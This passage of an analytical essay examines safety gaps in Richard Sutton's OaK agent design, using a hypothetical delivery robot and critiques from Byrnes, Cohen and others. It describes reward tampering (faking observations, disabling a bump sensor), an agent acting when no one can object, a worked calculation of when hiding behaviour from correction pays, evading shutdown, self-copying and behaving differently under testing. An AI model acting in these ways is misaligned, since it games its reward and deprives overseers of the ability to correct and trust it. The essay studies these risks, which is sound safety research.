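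The goal-seeking agent is closest to feature attainment because its goal is defined entirely in terms of what it observes. It also prefers to reach its goal quickly, so each extra step halves the value of success. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box once it believes the box exists with a probability above

2^(steps to fake the goal − steps to achieve it)

If faking takes two steps and the real thing takes ten, the threshold is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, so the agent would try the box even if it thought the box very unlikely to exist. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one doesn't use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from fake observations.

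*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not full proofs. No real robot has a perfect delusion box either, but a much cruder shortcut could have the same effect. In a hypothetical example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

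Suppose the delivery robot can adjust its camera, and at one setting it mistakes a coat stand for the customer. Switching to that setting takes five steps, while the real customer takes 60 steps to arrive. If both situations have a stopping value of 30, then ignoring other penalties, the discounted value is 0.99⁴ × 30, or about 28.8, for the false customer and about 16.6 for the real one, so the robot learns to adjust its camera.

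OaK has a partial defense against this. The robot can't deliver a parcel to the coat stand, so it gets no reward there, and the ordinary weight of "customer present" falls, perhaps from 8 to 1. Planning uses the ordinary weight, so it stops selecting the option, which OaK eventually deletes.

The subtask does not correct the mistake. Its bonus weight comes from past highs, so it can stay at 8. The stopping bonus then grows from 0 to 7 as the robot learns that the feature has become misleading. The robot also undervalues real customers, because the feature's lowered weight applies to them too.

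A better feature, such as "customer present with the camera at its normal setting", could solve this. It would predict reward more accurately, so the robot would have a reason to construct it and rank it highly. The literature describes similar remedies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes rewards that depend on the agent's history or its beliefs about the world, and *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its inferred model of the world instead of its raw observations. An OaK agent's features can include its history, so it could learn something similar.

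The robot will construct a more accurate feature only where errors in the current one reduce its reward. If it keeps "path clear" high by disabling its bump sensor, and the reward includes no penalty for bumping into people, it has no incentive to construct a better feature. If there is a penalty but it depends on the bump sensor, disabling the sensor also removes the penalty.

In their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues thanked Mark Ring, among others, for useful discussions. The paper does not address whether an agent might attain a feature in this way.

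### What the published designs leave out

Neither the 2022 paper nor the Alberta Plan includes a list of features the agent must not pursue, a limit on side effects that is separate from the reward, or a step in which someone approves a subtask before the agent adopts it. The abstracts of Sutton's later talks, from Amii and MIT CSAIL, don't mention any of these either, although a one-paragraph abstract might well omit them.

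Their absence from the 2022 paper is not surprising, because that paper is about planning efficiently in grids where nothing can go wrong. The Alberta Plan, which has broader aims, acknowledges that the consequences of more capable AI are hard to foresee and that every powerful technology can be abused, but it expresses the conviction that the overall effect will be good.

A designer could impose some limits, because the 2022 paper defines a set of features that have subtasks, and the designer could keep certain features out of it. This would work for features the designer wrote by hand. It would be much harder for learned features, since nobody may know what a given hidden unit responds to, and the agent could build a new feature that largely duplicates an excluded one.

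The definition of an option once included a set of states where the option could start, which a designer could also have used as a limit. For example, an option for driving fast could have been available only in empty corridors. The 2022 paper dropped this set, and *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* also assumes that any option can start anywhere. Restoring the set would still not control what the robot does after an option starts.

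### Do the subproblems stay subordinate to the main reward?

A defender of OaK could reply that the subproblems need no separate limits. Sutton and colleagues wrote that every subtask in STOMP is ultimately used for planning, and planning serves the main reward. On this view, open doors are only a means to the robot's main reward, so its subproblems add no independent goals. Sutton and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows fairly naturally from their design.

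Adding an option to the planner can't change the true best value of any situation, because running the option and then behaving as well as possible is just one way of behaving, and it can't earn more than the best way. When the agent's estimates are accurate, the option can only help the planner find that value sooner, as it did in the two-room grid.

Reward-respecting subtasks are also more closely tied to the main reward than the skills in Dayan and Hinton's *feudal reinforcement learning*, which hides that reward from the lower-level learners. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains that those learners can develop reusable skills whether or not a manager's current command serves the overall goal. In Sutton's design, the agent takes the main reward into account both when it learns an option and when it decides whether to use it.

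The defense is weaker when the estimates are inaccurate, as they will be in any large world. In the 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues accept that no model can be complete and accurate. The choice of subtasks then affects what the agent does as well as how fast it plans. If the robot has learned to get through doors but never to ask for help, it will plan routes through doors well but may overlook the benefits of asking.

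The connection to the main reward also depends on how the agent runs its options. If the agent has too little time to reconsider on every step, it might run an option to its end. The option's policy, including any effect of its stopping bonus, would then control the robot until the option stopped. The same is true whenever the robot practices an option to learn it.

Even perfect subordination would not limit the subproblems' scope very much. Suppose a porter keeps closing the front door to save heat, and an open door is worth 5 to the robot. The robot will reopen the door whenever doing so increases its expected reward. It may not value open doors for their own sake, but that makes little difference to the porter, whose inconvenience doesn't lower the robot's reward unless the reward is defined to include it.

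Ring and Orseau considered a more extreme example, in which a reward-maximizing agent could use a delusion box and the world could rewrite the agent's program. The box let the agent give itself the maximum reward at all times, so it could lose reward only if its program changed. They argued that in a simple case, the best possible agent would behave exactly like one whose only goal was to survive. Its single final goal would still be reward, with survival only a means to it.

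The defense therefore answers the worry that each subtask gives the agent a new final goal, at least when the agent's estimates are good and it keeps reconsidering its options. But the defense does not show that the subproblems will be narrow, brief or harmless, because the agent can pursue a subordinate goal for as long as doing so serves the main reward, and by any means the reward makes worthwhile.

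### The limits compared

| Part of the design | Content | Duration | Means | Number | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the subtask | No limit | Discourages delay if steps cost reward | Puts a price on harms the reward includes | No limit | Puts a price on uses the reward includes |
| Stopping rule | No limit | Ends an option when stopping looks at least as good | No limit | No limit | No limit |
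| Discounting | No limit | Makes distant results worth less | Favors shortcuts | No limit | No limit |
| Average reward | No limit | Charges for time at the agent's usual rate of earning | Favors shortcuts when the agent earns a lot | No limit | No limit except on time |
| Planning | Filters out what doesn't seem to help the main task | Allows a change of option on every step | Rejects costly means if the estimates are accurate | No limit | No limit |
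| Replacement | Removes what hasn't been useful | No limit | No limit | Limits the number at one time, but not over a lifetime | Frees memory for new subproblems |
| Finite computation | No limit on subject | No fixed limit | No limit | Limits the number at one time | Limits memory and computing time, but not external resources |
| Current features | Limits subjects until the agent constructs new features | No limit | No limit | One subtask per feature, without the option keyboard | No limit |
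| Sensors and memory | Exclude what the agent has no information about | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

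## Can the main reward or human oversight limit the agent?

The main reward could greatly limit the delivery robot if someone wrote the right limits into it. Every penalty in the main reward also counts in the robot's subtasks, and its planner favors actions that earn more reward. People could also watch the robot and step in if the reward left something out. Both limits depend on choices that Sutton's design leaves open, starting with who decides what the robot is rewarded for.

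### Who sets the reward?

In Sutton and colleagues' Alberta Plan, the reward comes from the environment, which can include a program that an engineer wrote and installed inside the robot's own casing. The plan doesn't address who should write that program, and accounts of the OaK talks don't settle the matter either. In galtay's notes on the 2025 talk, the reward is a "received scalar signal" with no specified sender.

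When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the reward function of a general agent would be, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary" (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. This is a reasonable position for a scientist, because a theory of how agents pursue goals need not specify the goals. But the theory offers little help to someone who has to choose goals for an office robot.

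Sutton added that the reward should probably depend partly on the agent's growing understanding of its environment. That would help an agent that has not yet found any other reward, but it would also make a wider range of subproblems worth keeping. A delivery robot rewarded for understanding would have a reason to open cupboards, or to follow people to see where they went, even when this did not help it deliver parcels.

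### Rewards from measured consequences

The fullest proposal comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, a former student who worked on the Go program AlphaGo. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone knows whether it works. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens afterward. A fitness assistant could use the person's resting heart rate, and a language tutor could use exam results. A person's own report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good.

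Silver and Sutton concede that people could not steer an assistant whose reward was a single measured signal. They therefore suggest using a neural network to combine many signals into a reward based on what the user has asked for, and adjusting the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as two levels of optimization, in which the agent maximizes the current reward while a second process changes the reward to get better feedback from the user.

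Suppose the delivery robot props the front door open for ten minutes at a time. This adds 2 to its reward through faster deliveries but annoys the porter, who is trying to save heat. The reward also includes a penalty for each minute the door stands open, which starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 with each complaint from the porter. After four complaints, the penalty for ten minutes is 2, which cancels the gain. After the fifth, it is 2.5, so the robot does better to shut the door. This method has an advantage over a fixed list of penalties because the designer didn't have to foresee the problem.

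But the harm has to happen first, and somebody has to notice it and object. That is tolerable when the harm is a cold hallway, but much less so when it is a person knocked down the stairs. Silver and Sutton write that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward, but they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

An OaK agent might also be slow to respond to a correction. It learned its option for reaching the open door, and the model of that option, under the old reward. The subtask's bonus weight comes from past highs, so the porter's complaints would not lower it. Planning would stop using the option once the model and the ordinary value estimates reflected the new reward, and continual learning should help them adjust. No published experiment appears to have tested reward-respecting subtasks while the reward was changing.

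Silver and Sutton also think the slowness of the physical world may limit how fast AI can improve itself. A new drug, for example, needs trials that no AI can finish overnight. The point holds for drug trials, but it is weaker for agents that pool what they learn. A thousand delivery robots would gather almost three years of experience every day, and Sutton told Patel that copying knowledge from one digital mind to the next would be a huge saving. Some agents would hardly touch the physical world. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an agent that learns from experience could operate entirely on the internet, for example by routing packets of data. Even if the physical world slows the growth of an agent's abilities, it doesn't restrict what the agent does with the abilities it already has.

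### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this type of agent, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their plan for the reward would fail. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) starts with *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

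If the fitness assistant's reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the assistant could increase that reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful assistant could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Byrnes argues that adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can then earn reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the mix of signals doesn't help either if every mix has such a loophole.

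In OaK, for example, each of the porter's complaints is followed by lower reward, so the robot might learn to place a low value on situations in which the porter was about to complain. The feature "porter at lunch" would become valuable when the robot wanted the door open and worthless otherwise, and a feature whose value varies in this way qualifies for a subtask. The robot might then learn to make its trips when nobody was there to object.

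Byrnes's other main concern is that a planner judges its plans by learned value estimates, as the planner in the two-room grid did, and these estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The real reward corrects them only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug that their brains would reward them for taking. Some take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, so that their rewards match what they already value. In comments under the post, Byrnes accepts that an agent that never stops learning soon gets used to new situations. The danger then lies mainly in irreversible actions and in situations that the agent deliberately avoids exploring.

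Designers currently deal with bad behavior by stopping the agent, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents plan well enough to treat the correction as another obstacle. Suppose that, by a robot's current values, continuing unchanged is worth 30 and continuing after a correction is worth 20. If hiding its behavior always works and reduces the value by 1, the robot does better to hide whenever its chance of being discovered otherwise is above 10%. To reach this result, the robot needs a model that predicts what its designers will do, but it doesn't need to dislike them.

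This objection matters more for more capable agents. A delivery robot can't coerce an office manager, so Silver and Sutton's proposal looks sensible for such a machine. But Sutton presents OaK as a route to superintelligence, and the objection is much harder to dismiss for a superintelligent agent. Byrnes argues that most people are kind partly because of innate social drives, and that language models pick up kind behavior from human text. An agent that starts with nothing specific to the world would have neither source of kindness. He thinks a reward function that leads to real compassion probably exists, since human brains have something like it, but he says nobody knows how to write it.

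One commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case the solution would arrive in time. That is possible, but developers would mostly have to fix the cheating that makes an agent less useful. An agent that did excellent work while concealing what it was doing would not slow their progress.

Silver had discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast before Byrnes wrote. He suggested a system whose overall goal was human well-being and which would change course when it began to cause distress. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, but neither he nor Silver appears to have published the worked-out reward function that Byrnes asked for. Silver has since cofounded Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion.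 The company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

### Testing an agent that never stops learning

Even if nobody can write a reward without loopholes, people could still test the agent before relying on it. Suppose the office manager has the robot make 300 deliveries and sees no accidents. If accidents happened on 1% of deliveries, the probability of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The manager can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the robot behaves in use as it did in the test and does not change after the test.

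Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that agents that plan over the long term have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They think testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents, which may behave differently outside a test. If an agent can recognize a test, passing it 300 times is no better evidence of safety than passing it once. Testers could give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but then the test itself would be dangerous. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

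This rule would clearly cover an agent that fulfilled Sutton's hopes for OaK but not today's office robots, so regulators would have to draw a line somewhere between them. OaK makes that awkward because the agent is meant to grow more sophisticated while it runs. It could be permitted when released and cross the line a year later.

Continual learning also means that the manager's robot keeps changing after it passes a test, while a frozen network stays the same. If a robot has room for three subtasks and replaces one a day, then by Thursday it could have an entirely different set from the one tested on Monday, along with different features, models and main policy. Silver and Sutton fairly point out that a fixed system can become badly suited to a world that has changed, so old test results lose some relevance for frozen systems too. But the owner of a frozen system can repeat the test on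 the same system to find out what has changed around it.

There are partial remedies. The manager could copy the robot's software each night, test the copy in a simulator and go back to the previous day's version if it failed, losing one day of learning. This test would be limited because a simulator is, in Sutton's description, microscopic compared with the real world. Engineers could also freeze some parts, such as the policy for braking near people, though this would be an exception to the Alberta Plan's temporal uniformity. A regulator could examine the learning algorithm instead of the trained agent. Sutton guesses that the core of such a mind would take five pages of code, which would be easy to read, but almost everything the agent knew and could do would have come from its experience.

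Sutton described a related danger to Patel. He said a future AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then merge what they learned. The imported knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that changed the AI that received it, and he expects this to become a big concern. Testing robots before a merge would not rule out this danger, because two robots that had each passed might produce an unsafe one when their owner merged them.

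### Reading the agent's list of subtasks

OaK might make oversight easier in one respect, because the agent has to keep an explicit list of what it is trying to bring about, which many learning systems lack, along with records of how useful each item has been. An overseer could look up which features the robot was learning to attain, how often planning chose each option, and what the option's model predicted would be true when the option stopped. If "porter at lunch" appeared on the list, the manager could ask why and delete the subtask.

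Whoever reads the list has to know what the features mean. An engineer can understand the hall-rug feature from its two parts, dragging wheels and a view of the lamp. If each new feature combines two from the level below, a feature ten levels up can depend on as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 original signals, and it may have no short description. A hidden unit in a neural network may be even harder to understand. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

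The overseer could run an option in a simulator to see what it does, much as Lintunen and Machado did with Wayfarer's options in Atari games. This would be manageable for one new option a day, but if the agent replaced thousands an hour, another AI would have to review them. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that using AIs to help supervise AIs is unlikely to work for agents of this kind.

Even a fully readable list would leave things out. The feature "still running" gets no subtask when its weight is constant, so a robot that worked hard to avoid being switched off might do so entirely through its main policy. An option's model predicts only the features the robot has, so the list would omit any harm that the robot had no feature for. Several harmless subtasks, such as finding a key, reaching a door and waiting for an empty corridor, could also add up to a plan that the overseer would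 have stopped. The list is still useful because the overseer could catch some problems early and with little extra work, and the agent needs the list anyway.

### Sutton's view of AI risk

Sutton is less worried than Byrnes or Cohen, and his reasons go well beyond the design of OaK. The Alberta Plan expresses a conviction that more capable AI will be good for the world but gives little argument for it. Sutton gives some of the argument in later talks and interviews.

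He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their minds and improve their thinking, so working out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also sees designing minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things can copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas people who design a mind will understand it and be able to change it. He also thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who is content with it.

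The argument about understanding only partly applies to OaK. The designers would understand the learning algorithm, but the agent would construct its own features and subtasks, which they might understand little better than parents understand a child's brain.

Sutton also argues that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans. He gives four premises: humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The argument, if it works, shows that succession will happen, but he told Patel that the results could be good or bad, so his optimism has to rest on something else. The last premise is also close to his critics' reason for fearing capable agents, which is that such agents would gain power.

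In Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton said that certain organizations and people spread exaggerated fears of AI because they benefit from them, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In another talk, which Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat was a property of AIs that "don't even exist yet" or something people were projecting onto them. Byrnes answers that Sutton readily predicts future agents' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, and that anyone can reason about their motives in the same way. That seems right, and it applies to OaK, whose published rules already allow some inferences about which subproblems an agent would pose.

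Sutton thinks people should recognize the limits of their control. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because others want something different and conflict follows. He would rather people worked toward local goals, such as goals for their own lives and families. In Shanghai he proposed decentralized cooperation as a sturdier basis for human and AI flourishing than a common purpose. Two years earlier, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he had argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

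Patel suggested that parents don't plan their children's lives but do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, and that developers could treat AI the same way. Sutton first asked whether any values existed that everyone could agree on. He then accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added one of his own, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. So he accepts giving AI good values but objects to one group deciding for everyone what those values must be.

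In 2026 he rejected Sequoia Capital's suggestion that humans would become irrelevant, and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for them. He expects many minds built to a single design, and Javed added that no system could learn everything, because two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. A world of many agents might offer some protection, since no single agent could predict and outmaneuver all the rest. The protection would be weaker if the agents had more to gain by cooperating against people. Byrnes compares them to the Europeans who reached the Americas, who could have profited from peaceful trade but in many cases profited more from conquest.

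Byrnes also thinks Sutton sees only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Much of the disagreement is about options between these two, because rejecting central control doesn't settle what reward any particular agent should have. In a decentralized world, a manufacturer, owner or user would still have to choose a reward for each delivery robot, and could use Sutton's own principle to choose it. If the reward included a penalty for overriding a person's refusal, the robot would have a reason to ask the porter before reopening the front door, although a valuable enough delivery could still outweigh the penalty.
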